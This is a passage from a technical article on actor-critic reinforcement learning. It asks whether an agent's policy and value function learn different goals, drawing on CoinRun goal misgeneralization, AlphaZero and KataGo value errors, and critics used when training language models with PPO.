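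That figure applies to new levels of the same kind, not to new agents. If all 114 cases came from one trained network, they are a single observation of how networks trained this way behave. At the same confidence level, seeing one network pass through the wall is consistent with only 5 per cent of such networks doing so. If five separately trained networks all passed through, one could conclude that most do, because five in a row would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if half of all networks did. Each CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor.

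One concern is that the location of a critic's highest value might vary between networks, as agents' preferences can. In another of the team's tests, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem in a maze had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, as though colour mattered more to it than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined this result with over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and which channel they used was arbitrary. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could change what an agent preferred.

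### Should a consistent agent have stopped?

Langosco and colleagues expected an actor that agreed with its critic to stay near the wall, where the value was highest. But the position a critic values most need not be its goal. In the five-cell corridor, cell 4 had the highest value, and it was one step short of the coin. In CoinRun's training levels the coin lay beside the wall, so an agent whose actor and critic agreed completely would have reached the position with the highest value and immediately moved on to touch the coin.

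The same critic values can give opposite predictions about an agent's behavior, depending on whether one asks which state the critic rates highest or where it expects the reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that the critic predicts 10 just before the permeable wall and 6 on the far side, with a discount factor of 0.9. A lookahead policy would stay where it is, because 10 is more than 6. But if the critic's predictions assume that the agent will move right, as it always did at this point in training, they are consistent with a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6 for passing through the wall. An agent that pursued this reward would go through.

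The results from the far side of the wall are also hard to interpret, because the agent never went there in training and the critic had no returns from which to learn the value of being there. The value may have fallen only because the wall, the most reliable sign of reward, was no longer ahead. The actor had no experience of the far side either, and it had no memory, so its choice of action could not depend on having already reached the wall without a reward. It may have just repeated the action that had always worked when a wall filled the right-hand side of the image.

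So a single step through the wall is weak evidence that the actor and the critic have different goals. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept running right while the critic's value kept falling, because a critic whose value tracks the wall gives no reason to leave the wall behind for good. The test does establish the narrower claim that the actor was not carrying out the critic's lookahead policy. It also rules out the possibility that the actor had learned to reach the wall and stop there, which fits everything the agent did when the wall was solid.

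### A proxy of a proxy

Langosco and colleagues described the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The designers intended the agent to reach the coin. The critic learned to predict reward from the wall, which stood next to the coin in every training level but not in the test. The actor, trained on the critic's value estimates, learned to move right because the wall was always on the right in training. Once the agent could pass through the wall, moving right took it away from the place the critic rated highest.

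This account fits the observations, and it implies an answer to the three-way question for this agent, which is that neither part kept the intended goal. The critic tracked the wall, the actor moved right, and both ignored the coin. This is easy to overlook because a disagreement between actor and critic suggests that one of them is right.

The claim that the actor's proxy derives from the critic's is harder to support. With λ at 0.95, the actor learned from both actual rewards and the critic's predictions. A reward that arrives *k* steps after an action contributes directly to that action's advantage with a weight of (0.999 × 0.95)^*k*, which is about 35 per cent for an action 20 steps before the coin and about 0.5 per cent for one 100 steps before it. Early in a level, the actor therefore learned almost entirely from the critic, as the claim requires, but near the wall it also learned a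 good deal from the coin's reward.

The actor could also have learned to move right from a critic that valued only the coin, because moving right earned the reward in the training levels whether the critic responded to the coin, the wall or both. To show that the actor's proxy came from the critic's, an experimenter would have to change what the critic had learned and see whether the actor changed with it.

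### CoinRun since 2022

As of October 2026, the permeable-wall test appears to have no published replication, although researchers have reproduced the actor's half of the result several times. On the website for their own paper, Shah and colleagues show videos, which they describe as cherry-picked, of a CoinRun agent that goes to the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the behaviour, but they did not measure the critic separately. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which is based on concept extrapolation, an approach to extending what an agent learned in training to new situations. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end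 and one for reaching the coin.

A person could choose between the two candidate reward functions by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. After 100,000 further training steps with the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. A more cautious agent, which pursued the average of the two candidates without a human choice, collected it in 65.42 per cent. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

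Like a critic, these candidate reward functions assign numbers to images, though ACE learned them separately. They show that the training images contained enough information to form both hypotheses, but not which of the two, if either, the standard agent's critic had learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provided better evidence about the policy in a related maze game. The true goal there is to reach the cheese, the proxy is to reach a corner, and the share of training levels with the cheese away from that corner varied. The paper scored each policy on both the true reward and a reward for reaching the corner, which was never used in training. Policies that scored badly on the true reward scored well on the corner reward, so they had not merely become incompetent. Scoring the critic in a comparable way would require its values from many positions in each maze.

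Some recent studies look inside the agents or study the critic separately, but they don't test whether a policy and its own value function favour different outcomes. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents with one another, including one trained with PPO, by mapping which parts of the image influence each one. Garcin and colleagues separated actors from critics in Procgen, the collection of games that includes the later version of CoinRun, and measured how much information each part's features carried.

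*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines the critic's own errors more directly. It trained agents to balance a pole under two strengths of gravity. The correct value for the same starting position was higher under weak gravity than under strong gravity. A critic shared between the two learned a value in between, while critics with a separate output for each gravity learned separate values. The paper also tested critics that receive information about the level in Procgen games. It studies how this averaging affects training, so it does not replicate the CoinRun result, but it shows that a critic can be wrong in a predictable way about every level it was trained on.

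*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the later finding most directly relevant to the critic. In the study, PPO agents in CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

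If the same is true of the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, it would explain why the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's value. The agent's actor and critic shared most of one network, so neither could respond to anything the shared features left out. The critic's prediction would then not have depended on the coin at all, so it would not reflect a trade-off between the coin and the wall. The agent that Hilton and colleagues examined did have a feature for coins, but it had trained for ten times as long, on a different version of the game and with a different network. Any of these differences, or chance variation between networks, could explain the conflict.

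## Disagreement in game-playing systems and language models

Langosco and colleagues had no correct values to check their critic against, but small board games can provide them. A computer can work out the result of perfect play from any tic-tac-toe position by following every continuation, and researchers call a game solved once this result is known. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) uses three solved games to examine AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In some positions, AlphaZero's policy chose a winning move while its value function predicted a loss.

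### Two heads and no term for agreement

AlphaZero has a single neural network with two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability *p*. The value head predicts the result as one number *v*, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

The program chooses each move by running a search, rather than simply playing the policy head's most probable move. The search explores many lines of play, favouring moves to which the policy head gives a high probability, and uses the value head to score the position where each line stops. The more often the search tries a move, the more likely the program is to play it. The resulting move probabilities are the search policy, π.

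After a game with result *z*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value head's prediction towards the result, the second pulls the policy head towards the search policy, and the third keeps the parameters small. Unlike PPO's loss, this one uses no advantage estimates, so the value head influences the policy head only through the search.

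No term in the loss compares *p* with *v*. Suppose the policy head gives a winning move a probability of 0.95 while the value head predicts −0.9. If the program goes on to win, the first term adds (1 + 0.9)² = 3.61 to the loss for the wrong prediction, but the contradiction between the heads adds nothing further. If the position never comes up in training, the wrong prediction doesn't add to the loss either.

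### Right moves, wrong values

Ordinary tic-tac-toe has so few positions that Grupen and colleagues could check AlphaZero's value head on every legal position. They trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games and had it play 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent. It soon learned to draw, the best possible result, but its value estimates were often badly wrong. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

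The paper measures squared error. Predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible error is 4, which occurs when the value head predicts a certain loss in a won position or a certain win in a lost one. An error above 1 is possible only if one player has a won position and the value head favours the other. Errors above 3 occurred in about 4 per cent of all legal positions.

A program can play perfectly with such a value head because the search compensates for the head's errors. Near the end of a game, many lines of play reach a finished board, where the rules determine the result and the program needs no prediction. Earlier in the game, the search averages over many predictions. In his doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) reports that play became considerably worse when he removed the search and let the policy head choose moves alone, so the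 search had been compensating for faults in both heads. He describes search as a crutch that allows the network to generalize poorly.

For larger games, the team had to look for bad positions. They made a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 matches against itself and forced it to choose the move with the lowest probability according to its search, so that it reached parts of the game rarely covered in training. They kept every endgame position where the value head's squared error exceeded 1. In these positions, the search policy and the value head disagreed substantially, as measured by divergence, which is 0 when their move probabilities are identical.

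The team also tried a two-part remedy. During training, the program sometimes chose its move by looking one step ahead with the value head instead of following the search. For each position it stored, it also stored the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differed most from the original's.

| Game | Positions found | Value error, before and after | Divergence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
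| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63, 1.20 | 1.41, 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36, 1.29 | 0.975, 0.425 |

The team selected positions for their large value errors, so the errors in the table do not represent typical play. This selection can also exaggerate an improvement, because a new network may do better on another network's worst positions by luck alone. Luck is a less likely explanation in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, where three separately trained networks had failed on the positions.

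The remedy reduced the errors to 1.20 and 1.29. A value head that always predicted a draw would still do better, with an average error of exactly 1, because every position in the table is a win for one side.

### What the divergence measures

To calculate the divergence, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a policy. It is a softened version of the lookahead policy, which always picks the next state with the highest value. Here a move *a* that leads to state *s*′ gets a probability proportional to exp(*v*(*s*′)), with the value taken from the point of view of the player who is choosing. If this policy is π_v and the search policy is π_p, the divergence is

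*D* = Σ π_p(*a*) log(π_p(*a*) / π_v(*a*))

This measure is zero only if the two policies give every move the same probability. It is a flawed test of agreement because values between −1 and 1 are too close together to produce a decisive policy. A policy computed from their exponentials can make one move at most about 7.4 times as likely as another.

Take a position with nine legal moves, one of which wins while the other eight lose. Suppose the value head is perfect and gives the winning move 1 and the others −1. The winning move's probability under π_v is then

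*e* / (*e* + 8*e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.48

A search policy that always plays the winning move agrees completely with the value head, but its divergence is −log 0.48, or about 0.73. A policy that chose among the nine moves at random would have a divergence of only 0.31, so by this measure it would look better aligned than the policy that always wins.

Draws make the problem worse. When the first player opens tic-tac-toe in a corner, the centre is the only reply that doesn't lose. The correct values are 0 for the centre and −1 for the other seven squares, which gives the centre a probability of 0.28. A perfect player with perfect values therefore scores 1.27 in this position, which is close to the 1.41 in the table, although the figures come from different games.

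The flaw also penalizes a value head that ranks moves correctly but gives cautious estimates. If it gave the winning move 0.3 and each of the eight losing moves −0.3, its divergence from a policy that always plays the winning move would be about 1.68.

Grupen and colleagues also trained an AlphaZero agent on ordinary tic-tac-toe from random starting positions, so that its training covered the whole game many times. Its values were accurate, with almost no large errors, yet its divergence was even higher than the standard agent's. The team concluded that a value function can be accurate and still be inconsistent with its policy. But one would also expect high divergence when accurate values are combined with decisive play. To avoid this ambiguity, one could simply measure the share of positions in which the search's preferred move is not among those the value head rates highest.

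The fall in divergence after the remedy is more convincing, because the positions and the number of legal moves are the same before and after. Part of the fall could still come from a less decisive search policy or from more extreme values. Also, π_p is the search policy, not the policy head. The search uses the value head, so some of the divergence reflects the difference between looking one move ahead and several.

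Even where the disagreement is real, it doesn't show that the two heads have different goals. The intended goal is to win, and the value head's estimates of who is winning are sometimes wrong. These errors are concentrated in positions that were rare in its training. The value head also gave different values to rotated copies of the same board, although rotation doesn't affect who is winning. Its values would be evidence of a second goal only if they rose consistently towards something other than winning, as the CoinRun critic's values rose towards the wall. Grupen and colleagues report no such pattern.

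### KataGo's confidence in lost positions

Grupen and colleagues suggested that policy-value disagreement might explain why strong Go programs lose to strange attacks. The best-known attacks are on KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it has a policy head, a value head and a search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These opponents lose to human amateurs, but they lead KataGo into positions it misjudges.

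Their most successful opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to outplay the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, it won 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.

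KataGo's value estimates show how the attack succeeds. For most of a typical game, KataGo predicts with over 99 per cent confidence that it will win. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. In some games the estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

The tic-tac-toe program played well despite bad values, but here KataGo's moves and value head are both wrong. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe, and its value head predicts a win for the same reason. An experimenter who only checked whether the two agreed would find little to worry about. The attack is therefore weak evidence that disagreement between the heads is to blame, and better evidence that both heads can misjudge the same positions.

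An earlier attack exploited the policy head. In Go a player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The opponent built a position in which KataGo appeared to control most of the board but would lose under the scoring rules used in its training, and the policy head then passed too early. This won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Against a version that examined eight positions per move, the win rate was 88 per cent if the attacker modelled that search exactly and 15 per cent if it did not. KataGo's better results with search don't show that the value head was more accurate than the policy head, because once the program considers passing, its search can also reach the end of the game and count the score.

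KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the attack under way. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but after further training the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the updated program when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The developers added more attack positions in February 2024, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version of the ring attack that still won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move.

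KataGo's mistakes also involve a single known goal, winning the game. Its value head predicts who will win, and in positions with large rings of stones it predicts the wrong player.

### Language models with and without a critic

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. For a mathematics problem, the model usually receives a reward only at the end, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The correct value of a partial solution is then the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there.

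PPO trains a critic to predict that probability. The critic is typically a second language model that outputs a number instead of text, so training it takes a lot of computing resources. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), training one for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes of memory.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25. Before the division, a correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a good step in a solution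 that fails.

A model trained with GRPO has no value function that could disagree with its policy, so the three-way question doesn't arise for a large share of recent open models. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO produced DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They cite memory, simplicity and the unreliability of critics' values as reasons.

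Researchers have since become interested in critics again. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few solutions, and GRPO caught up when there were more. Larger batches average out the noise that a critic helps to reduce, but not the critic's own errors. On short mathematics problems, at about 1,000 solutions per update, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic and tied with variants that relied on it less. On long tasks in a computer terminal, the methods tied only at about 2,000 solutions, the largest batch tested. The team had the resources for only one training run per setting on these tasks.

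The critics in those experiments also received information hidden from the actor. On the mathematics problems, they were given the correct answer and a worked solution. This is a legitimate way to train, because the model doesn't need its critic when it answers questions later. But it complicates any comparison of goals. If such a critic gives a low value to a line of reasoning that the actor pursues, the disagreement may come from the critic's extra information rather than from a different goal.

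### Can critics tell a good step from a bad one?

A critic is easier to test on text than in most video games, because an experimenter can return to any point in a solution by giving the model the same partial text again. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for each step of many solutions. They had the model finish 256 times from each point and used the share of correct answers as the true value.

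The team then checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best of five next steps that the model had written from the same partial solution. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For most of training, the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model did barely better than that, and it improved only slightly by the end.

The team's alternative to a critic, which estimates each value from just nine continuations, picked the best of five steps with high accuracy. There must therefore have been real differences between steps, which answers the possible objection that many steps make no difference to the outcome and the "best" of five may be best only by chance. Replacing the critic with these estimates also produced better models, so the critic's mistakes had been making the actor worse.

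The result is surprising because the critics looked well trained. Their explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect predictions of the final reward. But a critic can score this high without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. A critic that recognizes only which half a problem belongs to, and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the first word to the last, has an explained variance of 0.81.

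Later work suggests that real critics learn little more than how hard each problem is. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared the values of a PPO critic with the GRPO baseline, which is the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem. The differences clustered tightly around zero.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the true chance of success often jumped or collapsed between one step and the next while the critic's values hardly moved. They call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful solutions from unsuccessful ones, but its values varied less within each solution. Flattening also occurred in a simple maze game, where the critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

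They trace part of the problem to the training target. Every position in a solution has the same target, the final reward *R*. If the critic's predictions at *T* positions are *v*₁ to *v_T*, with average *v̄*, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/*T*) Σ (*v_t* − *R*)² = (*v̄* − *R*)² + (1/*T*) Σ (*v_t* − *v̄*)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions, so any variation within a solution adds to the critic's error. For a correct solution with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the error is 0.31, of which 0.06 comes from the variation. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have an error of 0.25, even if the chance of success had risen from 0.2 to 0.8.

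Averaged over enough solutions, squared error is still lowest when every prediction equals the true chance of success. But a critic is rarely trained on the same half-written solution twice, so it may never get enough evidence to move away from flat predictions. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share almost all of their text, produce nearly identical updates. When they trained the critic on only three widely spaced positions per solution, its errors within solutions fell by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on the position, and the actor improved too.

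A critic with inexact values can still be useful if they move in the right direction when a step helps or hurts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found that a standard critic's values did so 50.34 per cent of the time early in training and 45.91 per cent at the end. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one case, the model wrongly wrote that an equation had only one solution, and its true chance of success fell by 0.992 while the critic's value rose by 0.036.

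Such a mistake puts blame on the wrong step. With the settings in that study, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value just before the token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.60 before the false claim and 0.64 after it, and the answer turns out to be wrong, so the reward is 0. The claim gets an advantage of −0.60 and the next step gets −0.64, so training discourages the next step slightly more than the claim, even though the error was in the claim. With correct values of about 0.99 before the claim and 0 after it, nearly all the penalty would fall on the claim.

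The team also tested whether the critic was inaccurate only because the actor kept changing. *GRPO-λ* (2025) had warned that value models can drift away from their policies. When the team froze the actor and trained only the critic, a standard critic still got the direction right just 50.5 per cent of the time. The team's own critic, which calculates each value from a running total of changes, reached 52.7 per cent. The gain on this measure was small, but models trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on mathematics tests.

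*Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports better results. A standard PPO critic ranked pairs of partial solutions correctly about 78 per cent of the time near the end of a solution, and a critic with access to extra information did so about 94 per cent of the time. If many of the pairs came from different problems or different attempts, they would be easier to tell apart than two versions of the same step, so a standard critic could do much better on this test than at choosing the next step.

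*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined whether a critic's value could measure confidence in individual claims. The value failed to drop where an error occurred. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had led there. The paper explains that a critic predicts whether the final answer will be correct, not whether the current step is. This can explain why the value doesn't drop after a harmless error, or one that the model usually notices and corrects. It would not explain a failure to drop after an error from which the model almost never recovers, because such an error also makes the final answer wrong.

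Most of these studies compare the critic with its own actor's success rate. In the terms introduced for the corridor, they test whether the critic is accurate, not whether it is robust. The board-game study tested robustness instead, because its reference values assumed perfect play regardless of what the program would have done. Testing a language model's critic for robustness would require problems in which a feature that usually accompanies correct answers, such as a confident tone or a familiar layout, no longer does. A critic that hardly reacts to individual steps may still react strongly to such features.

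### When the critic steers the text

A critic can also help choose text after training, which is called value-guided decoding. The actor proposes several continuations, the critic scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats the process. This is the lookahead policy, restricted to continuations that the actor proposes.

*GRPO-λ* notes that value estimates have proved effective in this role, especially in systems such as AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, and that researchers have adapted the idea to language models. Several of these adaptations use no trained critic. In Tree-of-Thoughts, for example, the language model writes several lines of reasoning and evaluates them itself. When this works, it is evidence about the model's own judgement, not about the value function that PPO trained alongside it.

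The five-step test for PPO critics is in effect one round of value-guided decoding. Suppose the five steps would lead to a correct answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A perfect critic would choose the last, giving a 0.6 chance of success. A critic that ranks the steps at random would average 0.4, the same as if the actor chose one of them at random. Judging by Kazemnejad and colleagues' results, a standard critic would help little if it were used to choose each step of a solution.

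Value-guided decoding might do better with larger units. The critics that Li and colleagues studied could distinguish successful solutions from unsuccessful ones, so they might be able to choose among several complete or nearly complete solutions even though they cannot guide the writing of any one solution. The success of value-guided decoding therefore depends on how different the alternatives are, and a single result, good or bad, doesn't establish how much the critic has learned.

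If steering does improve the answers, the critic contains information that the actor alone does not use. The two disagree in the sense that they would choose different text. But better answers earn more of the reward on which both were trained, so in that case they share a goal and the critic is more accurate about which text serves it. Evidence of a different goal would be that the critic's values kept rising while the true reward fell as the program considered more continuations, and that the chosen texts shared a recognizable feature. Falling reward alone would not be enough, because a program that searches hard for high values will also find texts whose values are too high by accident.

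Such an experiment is limited because the critic can choose only among the continuations the actor generates. If all of these continuations pursue the actor's goal, the critic's choices will provide little evidence of a different goal.

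## Why parts trained on the same reward learn different things

PPO trains the actor and the critic on the same episodes and the same rewards, but no step of the method compares the features they rely on. They can therefore come to rely on different ones, as in CoinRun, where an agent's critic tracked the wall while its actor went right. The critic affects the actor's updates only through the advantages, where many of its errors cancel out. Their tasks also differ, because the actor has to pick the best action and the critic has to predict how much reward is still to come.

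### A baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Every advantage subtracts *V*(state), the critic's prediction for the state where the agent acted. Researchers call a critic in this role a baseline. In the simplest version of the method, training takes the return that followed an action, subtracts a baseline *b*(*s*), and multiplies the result by ∇log π(*a* | *s*), the direction in which the actor's parameters must move to make that action more likely. Averaged over the actor's own choices, the baseline's contribution is

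Σ π(*a* | *s*) *b*(*s*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) = *b*(*s*) ∇Σ π(*a* | *s*) = *b*(*s*) ∇1 = 0

The sum of the probabilities is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero.

Suppose an actor goes left with probability 0.25, and left returns 10 while right returns 0. One parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes left more likely. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.75 for left and −0.25 for right. With no baseline, the average update is 0.25 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.875, which favours left. If the critic predicts 100, the advantages become −90 for left and −100 for right. Going left then changes the parameter by −67.5 and going right changes it by +25, but the average update is still 0.25 × (−67.5) + 0.75 × 25 = 1.875.

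The individual updates are much larger, so the agent would need many more episodes to average out the noise. Schulman and colleagues give the general result that a baseline adds no bias if it depends only on the current state and what came before, not on the action being evaluated. In PPO, the baseline's effect cancels exactly only at the start of each round. A bad baseline can have some effect later in the round because PPO limits changes in probability differently for positive and negative advantages.

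### How errors at later states cancel

A critic also predicts the values of the states that come after an action, and these predictions enter the one-step advantages too. For an episode of three steps, the one-step advantages are

δ₀ = *r*₀ + γ*V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₀)

δ₁ = *r*₁ + γ*V*(*s*₂) − *V*(*s*₁)

δ₂ = *r*₂ − *V*(*s*₂)

The last line has no next value because the episode is over. If we discount these and add them up, each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

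δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ − *V*(*s*₀)

In the training corridor, an agent that starts in cell 2 reaches the coin in three steps. The correct values along the way are 8.1, 9 and 10, but here is the sum for a critic that predicts 5, 20 and 4:

| Step | One-step advantage | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 | 13 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 20 = −16.4 | −14.76 |
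| Cell 4 to the coin | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4.86 |

The total is 3.1, the true return of 8.1 minus the critic's starting value of 5. The wild predictions for cells 3 and 4 cancel out, and the 5 is only a baseline, so the critic has no influence on the average direction of the actor's updates when λ is 1 and episodes are complete. Given enough episodes, an actor could learn to reach the coin even if the critic's values were nonsense.

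### When the critic's errors reach the actor

The cancellation is incomplete when λ is below 1. With λ at 0, the first step in the corridor has an advantage of 13 instead of 3.1, because the calculation uses the critic's value of 20 for cell 3 without correction. With λ at 0.95, the advantage is 3.36, so most of the error is gone.

Three steps is a short episode, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. The value of the state *k* steps later enters the advantage with weight γ^*k* λ^(*k*−1) (1 − λ). With the CoinRun settings, each weight is at most about 0.05, but over a long stretch without reward, such as the early part of a level, the weights add up to about 0.98.

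Errors in the critic's predictions do harm when they differ between the states that different actions lead to. A critic that overrates states near walls, for example, gives steps towards a wall too large an advantage. If the critic overrates all states by the same amount, the excess is nearly the same whichever action the agent takes, so it behaves like a baseline and matters little.

Episodes that the program cuts short cause the same problem. If a round of data collection ends twenty steps after an action, the critic's value for the last state replaces the rest of the return. With a discount factor of 0.999, that value has a weight of 0.98 even when λ is 1. Estimating a return partly from a later prediction is called bootstrapping, and the critic's errors affect the estimate more when it includes fewer steps of real rewards.

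Schulman and colleagues connect this to reward shaping. A one-step advantage is the reward the agent would receive under potential-based shaping with the critic's value as the potential. Shaping with any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as the agent discounts the shaped rewards by γ. PPO discounts them more steeply, by γλ, so this guarantee no longer applies. The steeper discount loses no information if the critic is correct, because the expected shaped reward of every later step is then zero, but if the critic is wrong, the later steps contain corrections that the discount partly discards.

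### Actors that learn directly from the critic

Other methods tie the actor to the critic much more tightly. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is designed for continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor. Its actor μ outputs one action instead of a set of probabilities, and its critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return after a particular action. As *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains, the actor's loss is simply −*Q*(*s*, μ(*s*)), averaged over stored states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the resulting update, which follows from the chain rule:

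∇_φ *J* ≈ average of ∇_*a* *Q*(*s*, *a*) × ∇_φ μ(*s*), with *a* = μ(*s*)

Here φ stands for the actor's parameters. The reward does not appear in this formula. It reaches the actor only through the critic, which learns to predict *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, μ(*s*′)). For example, if the critic gives each steering angle *a* the value 5 − (*a* − 0.6)² and the actor outputs 0.2, the slope of the critic's output is 0.8, so training increases the angle until it reaches 0.6. Even if the best angle is really −0.5, training still moves the actor toward 0.6 until the critic changes.

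Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a randomized actor but a similar objective. It minimizes α log π(*a* | *s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), where α sets the size of a bonus for randomness. For a fixed critic, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/α). The actor is therefore trained to match the critic's ranking of actions, and a larger α makes the probabilities more even.

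Passing everything through the critic has drawbacks. *ACE* (2018), which is about ensembles of actors and is unrelated to the ACE algorithm tested in CoinRun, notes that nobody had proved that DDPG's updates improve the policy, even though the method worked well in practice. DDPG's critic also tends to overestimate values, and its actor is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

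A proxy in the critic's values should therefore pass more readily to a DDPG or SAC actor than to a PPO actor. But even in DDPG and SAC, the actor and critic may disagree out of distribution. The actor learns which actions the critic rates highest only in states that the agent has stored. In an unfamiliar state, the two separate networks may extrapolate differently, so the actor may not choose the action the critic rates highest.

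### The same action with different values

The loose connection between actor and critic explains how an actor can still learn well from a bad critic, but not why the two would learn different features. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) attribute the difference to the policy and the value function needing different information.

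Their example is two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal on the right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and in both the agent should move right. But a trained PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so at a discount factor of 0.999 the correct starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The critic can't infer a level's length from the arrangement, so to predict the difference it has to recognize the level. One way to do so is by the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one.

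The colour has no effect on how much reward the agent will collect, so its correlation with reward on the training levels is spurious and doesn't help on new ones. Raileanu and Fergus argue that the actor in a shared network can also come to depend on such features, and then act badly when the backgrounds change.

When an agent trained on 200 levels of the game Ninja played through a level, its critic's predictions rose in an almost straight line, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line, but that agent did better on new levels. Among six agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors tended to score better on new levels. This correlation is only weak evidence that accurate values harm the actor. Training on more levels should both improve the actor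 and make individual levels harder to memorize, so value errors and scores would rise together even if neither affected the other.

A comparison of designs is more convincing. Raileanu and Fergus built an agent with separate networks in which the policy network also learned to predict advantages, which depend much less on the length of a level than values do. A two-step detour, for instance, lowers the return by about 0.02 in either Ninja level. On a scale where PPO scores 100, their agent averaged 131 on training levels and 162 on new ones across the 16 Procgen games. Phasic policy gradient, which trains the actor's features to predict values, scored higher on training levels (145) but lower on new ones (152). Their agent also did worse on new levels when its policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even though a separate network still supplied the critic. That variant isolates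 the effect of value prediction on the actor's features, but they tested it on only four games.

They also tried to remove information about progress through the level from the policy's features. They trained a second network to predict which of two observations came first from their features, and trained the policy network to make the order impossible to predict. The average score on new levels rose from 162.3 to 163.7, well within the variation of about 6 points between runs.

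A critic that memorizes levels is inaccurate on new ones, but it can still be robust. For example, a critic that mistakes a long level for a short one predicts too much reward throughout, but its values may still rise as the agent approaches the goal.

### Inspecting parts on an assembly line

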